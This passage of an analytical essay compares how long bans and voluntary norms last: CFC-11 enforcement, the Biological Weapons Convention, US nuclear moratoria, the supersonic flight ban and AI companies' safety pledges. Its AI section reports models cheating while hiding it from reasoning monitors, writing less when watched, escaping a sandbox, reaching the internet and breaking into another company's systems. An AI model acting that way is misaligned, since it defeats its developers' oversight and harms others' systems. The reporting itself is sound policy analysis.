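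The monitoring has gaps. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) concludes that the data are too uncertain to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped. It also estimates that emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas the treaty now covers, are up to eight times larger than expected.

A gap in the law may do more harm than the cheating. Reimann (2026) explains that countries must report the ozone-depleting chemicals they use to make other chemicals, but the treaty doesn't limit that use. Negotiators expected this use to decline and thought only about 0.5% of the chemicals would leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now leaks, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. More inspectors wouldn't help, because the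 factories aren't breaking any rule.

Enforcement also costs money. The treaty's fund for helping developing countries comply has $965 million for 2024–2026. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that the next three years would require between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that governments agreed on $695 million, 28% less than for 2024–2026.

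The cut may have many causes, but it shows how a ban can weaken without any change to its text. The referendum evidence suggests that public inattention tends to protect old laws from repeal. Inattention probably doesn't protect their budgets, because a smaller grant to a successful but little-known treaty won't upset many voters.

Voters can't easily judge the ban's success for themselves either. In 2025 the Antarctic ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and in 2026 it was the largest in a decade. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that scientists attribute the change to unusual weather and say the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

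### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling. The convention has no inspectors, so governments have to rely on their own intelligence services to find out whether others comply.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't inspect the site, and Russia didn't admit what had happened until 1992.

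The programme was hard to detect because biological weapons meet few of the conditions for easy enforcement. Laboratories can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines. They can also grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, so there is no scarce ingredient to trace. Unlike CFC-11, the bacteria leave no measurable trace in the atmosphere unless someone releases them, deliberately or by accident.

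The Soviet Union had enough police to close the laboratories at any time, but the state itself was violating the ban. Having few actors makes a ban easier to enforce only if someone else can monitor them.

Most other states seem to have kept their promise. AI Impacts notes that no country openly has a biological weapons programme and suggests a significant taboo against using such weapons. Soviet secrecy is some evidence for the taboo, since a government that expects no condemnation has less reason to hide its programme. But Soviet leaders also had a military reason to hide theirs, because other countries might have resumed their own programmes in response.

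Sceptics think most states gave up biological weapons because they weren't much use. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal and the Biological Weapons Convention didn't yet exist. The convention therefore can't have caused that decision, and moral disapproval may have had little to do with it.

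The taboo on biological weapons may well be stronger against use than against development, because governments are shamed only for what others know about. Many people would probably learn of a government's anthrax attack on a city, but a secret laboratory may go unnoticed. The norm could therefore have discouraged attacks for decades while doing little to stop the Soviet programme. It would be better tested if biological weapons became much more useful, because restraint would then be harder to explain by their military drawbacks.

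### Does capacity matter more than opinion?

| | White phosphorus matches | CFC-11 | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of actors | Few large firms (seven principal British makers in 1905) | Few large producers before the ban, then probably many small factories | Few states |
| Visibility | High, because chemists can test a match | Low at the factory, high in the air | Low |
| Substitutes | Good | Good, though some foam makers still preferred CFC-11 | Other weapons |
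| Monitoring | Factory inspections and product tests | Air measurements, then national inspections | None under the treaty |
| Outcome | The use of white phosphorus in matches ended | Illegal production rose, then mostly stopped | A large secret programme broke the ban |

CFC-11 is the best evidence that enforcement capacity can matter more than public opinion. Few people had any view on the chemicals in insulating foam, and nothing suggests that public opinion changed much between 2012 and 2019. Yet emissions rose by almost a quarter and then fell below their earlier level. Changes in enforcement explain this rise and fall much better than changes in the norm.

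The Soviet biological weapons programme is the opposite case, and it supports the same conclusion. Disapproval of these weapons was widespread, but there were no inspections, and the disapproval didn't prevent a huge violation.

However, none of these bans faced a public that wanted the forbidden product back. People could still light fires and keep food cold, so most of them probably never noticed the bans. The evidence therefore suggests that enforcement capacity can replace public attention, but not that it can overcome public opposition, which ruined Prohibition.

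Another objection is that the successful bans had support from elites, meaning the politicians, officials, scientists and company managers who decide whether a ban works.

 

*Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) quotes the atmospheric scientist Stefan Reimann, who credits the Montreal Protocol's success to close cooperation between science, politics and industry. When the illegal CFC-11 was discovered, the European fluorocarbon producers' group EFCTC welcomed further investigation and wanted prompt action against the source, although it thought the effect on the ozone layer would be small. Match manufacturers likewise had a safe product to sell by the time the main bans arrived.

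On this view, enforcement capacity depends partly on elite support. Governments decide how many inspectors to hire and whether to let foreign scientists check their claims, and a government that dislikes a ban will hire few inspectors and allow little outside checking. AI Impacts argues that an institution won't maintain itself, however powerful it is, if even the elite stop believing in it. The Soviet leadership didn't believe in the Biological Weapons Convention, and signing it made little difference.

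The objection is largely right, but elite support isn't enough either. China had accepted the ban on CFCs years before the illegal production began, and the production still grew until someone detected it. A ban on an industrial technique seems to need both detection and the support of the few people who can act on what is found. Those conditions are still much easier to meet than keeping the support of millions of voters.

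It also makes such a ban vulnerable, because one government or a few large companies could undermine it by changing their minds. A company that can sell a substitute may welcome a ban that forces its competitors to switch too. A company without a substitute stands to lose its whole business, and an industry with only a few firms can organise against a ban more easily than one with thousands.

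## What happened to nuclear power and supersonic flight bans when opinion shifted?

Nuclear power is a better test than white phosphorus or CFCs of what happens to a ban when the public comes to favour the banned technology, because few people ever wanted the other two back. Many US states and several European countries stopped new reactors decades ago, and pollsters have asked Americans about nuclear energy ever since. The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land is about as old, and regulators proposed replacing it in 2026.

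### American bans on new reactors

Rhode Island restricted new nuclear plants in 1974, and California did so in 1976. Twelve other states followed, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports nuclear power. Few of them banned new plants outright. Some required a vote of the legislature or the public first, and others allowed no new plants until the federal government had a permanent site for nuclear waste. The lack of such a site was a main reason for the restrictions, but legislators also worried about safety and cost, especially after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania.

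California can't permit a new nuclear plant until its energy commission finds that a permanent means of disposing of high-level waste exists. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026) explains how this moratorium survived a challenge by the utility PG&E. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but states may make economic decisions about power plants. The US Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983 because a plant with nowhere to send its waste could have unknown costs.

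The moratorium therefore has a legal basis that doesn't depend on fear of accidents. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) asked opponents of nuclear expansion for their main reason, and 44% gave safety while only 14% gave toxic waste. The moratorium's legal condition is still unmet because the federal government has no permanent site for spent fuel, which federal law required it to start accepting by 1998. The ban lasts until a federal project succeeds, so California's legislators have never had to renew it.

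Most Californians may not have opposed nuclear power when the moratorium began. In June 1976 they voted on Proposition 15. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)* describes it as a ban on new plants that would also have limited existing ones to 60% of capacity, and to less each year after five years. *Fallout From the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) reports that voters rejected it two to one. The legislature passed a milder, conditional ban that same year.

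### How long did the bans outlast opinion?

Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. Gallup (2023) lists the results:

- 57% were in favour in 1994, but only 46% in 2001.
- Between 51% and 62% were in favour in every poll from 2004 to 2015.
- Support fell to 44% in 2016, then recovered to 49% in 2019, 51% in 2022 and 55% in 2023.

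Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports 61% support for nuclear energy in 2025. The margin of error is about 4 points, so a result of 49% or 51% doesn't reliably show which side had the majority.

We calculate the lag by subtracting the year majority support began from the year of repeal. Support rose above 50% more than once, so the table uses both 1994, when a poll first showed a majority, and 2022, when the current run of majorities began. The U.S. Department of Energy gives the first four repeal dates, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance gives those for Illinois and New Jersey.

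| State | Ban adopted | Ban repealed | Latest national support | Years since 1994 | Years since 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin | 1983 | 2016 | 44% | 22 | Repealed earlier |
| Kentucky | 1984 | 2017 | 44% | 23 | Repealed earlier |
| Montana | 1978 | 2021 | 49% | 27 | Repealed earlier |
| West Virginia | 1996 | 2022 | 51% | 28 | 0 |
| Illinois | 1987 | 2025 | 61% | 31 | 3 |
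| New Jersey | 1970s | 2026 | 61% | 32 | 4 |
| California | 1976 | Still in force | 61% | 32 so far | 4 so far |

Counting from 1994 exaggerates the lag, because support later fell below half. For West Virginia, it gives a lag longer than the ban itself lasted, because the state adopted the ban when a national majority already favoured nuclear energy. But counting from 2022 understates the lag, because it ignores the run of majorities between 2004 and 2015. No state fully repealed its ban in those 11 years, which is probably the best evidence here of bans outlasting a shift in opinion.

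Whether opinion has shifted also depends on the survey question. A ban on construction stops plants from being built near people, and many who like nuclear energy in general don't want a reactor nearby. Gallup (2026) reports that 63% of Americans opposed a plant in their area in 2001, 59% in 2007 and 53% in 2026. By this measure, a majority is still opposed, but six states repealed their bans anyway.

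Pew asked about building more plants in the country, which is closer to what the bans forbid. Support rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, so it became a majority sometime in between. The lag for Illinois and New Jersey is therefore at most six years, and Wisconsin and Kentucky repealed their bans well before there was a majority.

These polls are all national, and opinion differs by state. In *Majority of Californians Oppose New Nuclear Energy Projects*, Higham (2013) reports that most Californians opposed building more plants, whatever their party, region or age. A later PPIC survey, *Californians and the Energy Transition*, found that 48% of adults and 54% of likely voters favoured building more in the state. So although California's moratorium looks decades out of date compared with national opinion, it has outlasted its support among Californians only briefly, if at all.

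### What led states to repeal their bans?

Public opinion doesn't explain the early repeals well. In 2016, Wisconsin became the first state to repeal its moratorium, and that was the only year in which Gallup found a majority against nuclear energy. High energy prices don't explain Wisconsin's repeal either. Gallup notes that gas prices were relatively low that year and thinks this may be why support for nuclear energy fell.

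Party control fits the timing of the repeals somewhat better. Republicans favour nuclear energy more than Democrats do, by 74% to 46% in Gallup's 2025 poll. Kentucky repealed its ban a few months after Republicans won the state's House of Representatives for the first time in almost a century. Montana repealed its ban in the first year of a Republican governor, after 16 years of Democratic ones. But Republicans had controlled Wisconsin's government since 2011, so a change of party can't explain why repeal came five years later. Voters in these states may also have favoured nuclear energy earlier than Americans as a whole. If so, repeal lagged behind opinion in those states, which national polls wouldn't show.

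Democrats governed Illinois and New Jersey, where energy demand and climate policy seem to have mattered more. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance attributes recent repeals to rising electricity demand, the need for reliable low-carbon power and hopes of new jobs. Big technology companies had also promised to support nuclear power because their AI data centres need a lot of electricity.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker quickly changed his position on the state's nuclear ban. Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025) recounts that he vetoed a repeal in 2023, agreed later that year to allow projects of up to 300 megawatts from 2026, and in August 2025 signalled support for full repeal. The rest of the ban ended at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*. Pew found that Democratic voters'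 support for more plants also rose by 15 points between 2020 and 2025, to 52%. This shift in opinion may not have caused the repeal, but it probably made it politically safer for a Democratic governor to sign.

New Jersey had never explicitly banned nuclear power, but Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026) explains that a coastal development law required a federally approved method of waste disposal, which nobody could meet. In April 2026 Governor Mikie Sherrill, who had taken office in January, signed a law that accepts safe storage instead. This made the requirement achievable without the state having to decide whether nuclear waste was still a problem.

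Support for nuclear restrictions persists in some states. World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* lists eight states with long-standing moratoria in 2026: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that a study for Hawaii recommended keeping the state's ban. In New York, where the governor wants five times as much new nuclear power as before, a state senator planned to propose a new two-year moratorium.

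### California's moratorium in 2026

California legislators tried several times to loosen the moratorium. LegiScan's *CA AB305* records that one bill to amend it died in January 2026. PolicyRisk's *California AB 1757* shows that another nuclear bill lost a committee vote nine to four in April.

A third bill, AB 2647, would have exempted reactor designs that the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed. Environmental groups objected that the state still had nowhere to send the waste and that the Trump administration was weakening federal safety oversight. Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) reports that the exemption was removed days before the bill's first committee hearing, leaving only a study of nuclear power.

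The Assembly gave the weaker bill its final approval by 71 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), requires the state's energy commission to report by January 2028 and recommend any changes to the moratorium.

The study may be a way to avoid a decision, but the moratorium had also limited what officials knew. The bill's sponsor, Lisa Calderon, noted that state agencies counted nuclear power as clean energy in 2021 but left it out of their models for meeting California's climate goals because new plants were illegal. A ban can thus reduce the evidence its opponents need to argue for repeal. The new law lets agencies evaluate nuclear power despite the ban.

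California's statutes aren't consistent on the subject, either. One section still declares that the state's policy is to encourage nuclear energy wherever feasible.

### Phase-outs in Europe

Germany's law closing its nuclear reactors came into full effect after public opinion had turned against the closures. A 2002 law banned new reactors and limited the lives of existing ones, but Angela Merkel's government extended those lives in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on the extension, and the oldest reactors shut down. By the end of that summer, parliament had passed a law to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

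The gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the closure of Germany's last three reactors until April 2023. By then, 59% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the phase-out was wrong and 34% thought it was right. The coalition that took office in 2025 didn't plan to reopen the reactors, although its largest party had opposed closing them. So the policy outlasted majority support by at least two years. It also needs hardly any enforcement, because the owners have begun dismantling the reactors and restarting them would be very expensive.

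The Fukushima accident had little visible effect on American opinion. Gallup found 57% in favour of nuclear energy a few days before it and 57% a year later. Whether an accident leads to a ban depends largely on how strong the opposition already is and who is in government.

Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out before completing it. A 2003 law banned new reactors and required existing ones to close after 40 years, the last of them in 2025. After Russia invaded Ukraine, worries about energy supply led the government to extend the lives of two reactors by ten years. A change of government in February 2025 led to the policy's repeal after 22 years. Parliament approved the repeal that May by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Two more reactors still closed later that year.

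Other European countries have gone less far:

- **Switzerland:** 58% of voters approved an energy law in 2017 that bans new reactors. In August 2025 the government sent parliament a proposal to lift the ban. Opponents can demand another referendum if parliament agrees.
- **Italy:** The country closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but 94% of voters rejected its plans three months after Fukushima. In 2025 Giorgia Meloni's government approved a draft law for another attempt.
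- **Denmark:** Parliament excluded nuclear power from its energy plans in 1985, before the country had built a commercial reactor. In 2025 the government decided to study newer designs.

Italy shows that a change in opinion isn't always permanent, since a fear that seems to have faded may return after another accident. If the Italian government had started building reactors in 2010, the 2011 vote would probably have stopped them.

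### Did repeal bring reactors back?

Hardly any new reactors opened after some US states repealed their moratoriums on nuclear power. Pew counted three new US reactors in the decade to 2025, while eight closed. The three are in Tennessee and Georgia, neither of which repealed a moratorium.

This is weak evidence about the recent repeals because reactors take a long time to build. Construction of Vogtle 3 in Georgia began in 2013 and finished in 2023. A company that began planning a plant in Wisconsin on the day of repeal might still be building it.

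State bans can't have been the main obstacle to new reactors, because construction also stalled in the 36 states that never had a ban. AI Impacts points out that no reactor begun anywhere in the country after 1978 was completed until 2023. The main obstacle was most likely cost. Opponents of California's bill say that customers ended up paying $32 billion for Vogtle.

For most of the time the bans were in force, therefore, repealing them would not have restarted reactor construction. Hardly anyone had a project that depended on repeal, and a ban attracts little opposition when no company is losing money from it. This may explain why no state fully repealed its ban during the long period of majority support for nuclear energy up to 2015. Repeals became more common as companies and politicians grew interested in small reactors.

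California's moratorium mattered at first. One utility abandoned its proposed Sundesert plant in 1978 after legislators refused to exempt it, and PG&E presumably wouldn't have fought the moratorium to the Supreme Court if it had no effect. If costs had stayed low, the state bans might have prevented many more plants, but we can't know whether they would have held up against companies that badly wanted to build.

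Regulation may have been the main obstacle to new reactors in the United States, even though the country never banned them. AI Impacts argues that federal regulators kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomic. On this view, the rules that raised costs survived years of majority support for nuclear power. Regulation probably explains part of the halt in construction, but less than this argument implies. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected after the 1970s, and high interest rates made any expensive plant harder to finance.

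Verfassungsblog warns against assuming in hindsight that a technology nobody pursued was never viable. Nuclear power was viable in 1976, when US companies were building dozens of plants. Its economics were poor later partly because of political choices.

Public pressure can also end a practice that a ban allows to continue. California's moratorium applied only to new plants, so it didn't require the Rancho Seco reactor near Sacramento to close, but local voters closed it in a 1989 referendum after years of expensive breakdowns. Diablo Canyon, the state's last working nuclear plant, supplies nearly 9% of the electricity generated in California. In 2022 legislators let it run for up to five more years because the state needed it, but they kept the ban on new plants.

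### The supersonic flight ban

In 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, banned civil flights faster than sound over land. Aircraft flying at that speed produce shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud bang, called a sonic boom. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) traces the ban to public opinion surveys that found concern about noise, although the rule restricted speed rather than the boom itself.

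In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the supersonic flight ban and set an interim noise standard, as Mondaq's *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) explains. The FAA's proposal, published on 2 July 2026, would let aircraft fly faster than sound over land if the pressure from their booms was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, produced about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly 18 times the proposed limit.

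Operators could meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends shock waves upwards. If an aircraft flies high enough and only slightly faster than sound, the waves can turn back before they reach the ground. A test aircraft built by Boom Supersonic achieved Mach cutoff in February 2025, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026).

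The old ban still applies while the FAA works on the new rule. The comment period closed on 17 August 2026, and National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that environmental groups and noise campaigners were preparing to oppose the change. The FAA also has to write noise standards for take-off and landing, and it hopes to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027. The House passed a bill in March 2026 to require a similar change, and that bill was pending in the Senate when the FAA made its proposal.

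We can't calculate a lag between opinion and repeal, because nothing suggests that Americans have come to tolerate sonic booms. The proposed rule would still keep an aircraft like Concorde from flying at full speed over Kansas. New techniques allow supersonic flight without the noise, so regulators can drop the ban on speed while keeping the limit on noise, which is what people cared about. The order came from a new administration, and companies that want to sell supersonic aircraft gave it a reason to act.

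The type of law also mattered. Opponents of a state nuclear moratorium have to win over a legislature, but the supersonic flight ban was an agency rule, so the president could order its removal without a vote in Congress. Even so, the FAA expects to take about two years to remove it.

The ban may not have been the main obstacle to supersonic travel, either. It never applied over the open ocean, yet no airline has carried passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. Supersonic aircraft burn a lot of fuel per passenger, which makes them expensive to run. But airlines might have bought more of these aircraft if they had been allowed to fly them at full speed from New York to Los Angeles, and larger orders might have lowered the price. The ban could therefore have discouraged supersonic flight even on routes where it was legal.

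Repealing the ban on overland supersonic flight won't settle the question by itself. *FAA proposes new path for overland supersonic flight*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, notes that the proposal doesn't authorise routine commercial flights and that any new aircraft would still need extensive certification. The first real test will be whether airlines order supersonic aircraft for overland routes once they can legally fly them.

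## How long have AI developers' voluntary norms lasted?

AI companies promised to limit some of their activities before any law required it. Some of those promises have already ended, so we can compare how long they lasted with how long legal bans last.

A company's written pledge reflects a social norm only if other people expect the company to keep it and penalize the company if it doesn't. If a company deletes a pledge after a few years and nobody thinks worse of the company, the pledge was only a statement of its plans. In AI, the pressure to keep a pledge comes mostly from employees, recruits and rival companies, since customers rarely know how a company trains its models.

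Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how recruits can enforce a norm. When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell those companies why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, but it is plausible because companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

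### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI for drone surveillance. The American privacy group EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) reports that Google didn't renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* dates the promise to June 2018.

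Google dropped the pledge on 4 February 2025, after about six years and eight months. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" had disappeared from the company's principles. When asked why, a spokesperson sent a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier, so the change of government may have mattered too.

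The 2018 protest by Google employees seems to show a norm at work, since they disapproved of what the company was doing and it stopped. But Amazon and Microsoft had made no pledge like Google's, so the norm never covered the whole industry. Criticism in 2025 didn't have the same effect. Google's decision to drop its pledge shows that its managers no longer wanted to rule out building weapons, but not whether the company went on to build them.

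### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model would need at each level. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

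The commitment ended on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. It had lasted two years and five months. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- **The levels were hard to measure.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and trials like it take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
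- **Governments hadn't acted.** Anthropic had hoped that its evidence would persuade other companies and governments to adopt the same safeguards. Instead, American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **One company might be unable to comply.** The higher levels could require security that would stop the most capable foreign intelligence services, which the think tank RAND had described as "currently not possible".

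Anthropic also gave competition as a reason for narrowing its pledge. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement.

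The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some old requirements with goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Outside reviewers will have to check some of the company's risk reports. These additions may make the company easier to judge, but they don't require it to stop.

Anthropic's policy came closer to being a norm than Google's pledge did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, so developers evidently thought that a responsible company should have one. Some people also thought less of Anthropic for the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth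 anything. If they're right, ending one pledge weakened others still in force.

It isn't clear whether the commitment ever affected when Anthropic trained a model. Anthropic's list of the policy's successes includes stronger safeguards and imitation by other companies, but not a pause. However, the threat of a pause may have made staff build the safeguards in time, in which case the commitment worked without a pause.

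### Training against visible reasoning

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to check whether a model is planning to cheat or deceive. Penalising a model for reasoning that looks bad may make this check less useful, because the model may learn to write harmless-looking text while it continues to misbehave. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model they had penalised for writing about cheating on programming tasks learned to cheat without writing about it.

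Many developers therefore came to see training against visible reasoning as bad practice. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said it couldn't train the reasoning text to follow company policy or please users, because it might want to monitor that text later. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including some from rival companies, asked developers to preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning.

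This is closer to a professional norm than either of the pledges, because it grew out of a view of good practice that many people at competing companies share. Developers also give up less by following it than they would by pausing. But enforcement is weak, since outsiders can't watch a company train its models and researchers can't easily tell what other companies have done. We can't say with confidence how closely each developer has kept to it.

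The norm could also lose its value even if everyone follows it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model Astra. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, the model wrote down much less of it. Avoiding one kind of training doesn't prevent this, because something else may cause a model to respond to being watched.

### New norms in 2026

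While Anthropic was giving up its commitment to pause, many people in the industry were becoming more worried about the speed of AI development. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint letter. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress. None of the signatories promised to slow down, and the letter explains that each company faces strong competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

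John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. If most researchers privately favour slowing down but each thinks the others don't, a public list of names could quickly correct that mistake, as the British lockdown announcement did.

Also in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 12 September Amodei cited this incident as one of his reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

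1. Each company gives independent evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the call to slow down, but that President Trump dismissed it. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

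Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had already paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. She adds that it released Astra even though outside testers couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

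OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause in training lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed environments and fixed the flaws they found.

Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that no incident had caused the delay and that the company first wanted better security and alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. This makes the delay better evidence of a norm than OpenAI's pauses, which followed failures that OpenAI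 needed to fix anyway.

### What had become of them by December

OpenAI's pauses were over. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October. The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

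Anthropic's evaluators had started work by the end of November. The company also began a trial of a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on making later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

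| Pledge or practice | Began | State in early December 2026 | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons | June 2018 | Dropped in February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | September 2023 | Dropped in February 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| Not training against visible reasoning | September 2024, when OpenAI described it | Uncertain | At most 2 years 3 months so far |
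| OpenAI's first training pause | August 2026 | Over | A few weeks |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | September 2026 | At work | Under 3 months so far |
| OpenAI's second training pause | September 2026 | Over | 11 days |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November 2026 | Due to end in January at the earliest | At least 6 weeks |

The practice on visible reasoning has the least certain start date because nobody announced it as a rule. The pauses were meant to be short, so their ending was not a failure.

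People disagree about how much Anthropic's delay matters. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would give up half of a twelve-week lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, argues that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic also released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so what customers could buy that autumn wasn't delayed.

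The criticism about verification is mostly fair, but the same post mentions a partial answer. Before selling shares to the public in November, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so outsiders have some reason to believe a voluntary promise made in one, although securities law doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep delaying.

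Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that Amodei's essay is a step forward but thinks companies should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. The norm that strengthened in 2026 is therefore against going too fast, and its supporters disagree about what counts as too fast. That disagreement makes the norm hard to enforce, because a company that wants to resume training can usually argue that it has waited long enough.

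### Could stigma slow AI more than regulation?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI more than even very strict regulation. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and violent attacks that used it to cause a public backlash within about 20 years. If people came to see building advanced AI as evil, and not just risky, he thought the industry would lose several things it needs:

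- **Researchers.** They are used to high status and have other well-paid careers open to them, so many would leave a field that embarrassed their families.
- **Money.** Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too, and falling share prices would frighten others.
- **Suppliers.** Chip makers, cloud companies, banks and landlords would refuse to deal with AI companies for fear of sharing the stigma.

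Stigma would also make laws easier to pass and enforce. Miller expected people who thought AI development was evil to watch and report their friends and colleagues, so the state would need to detect fewer violations itself.

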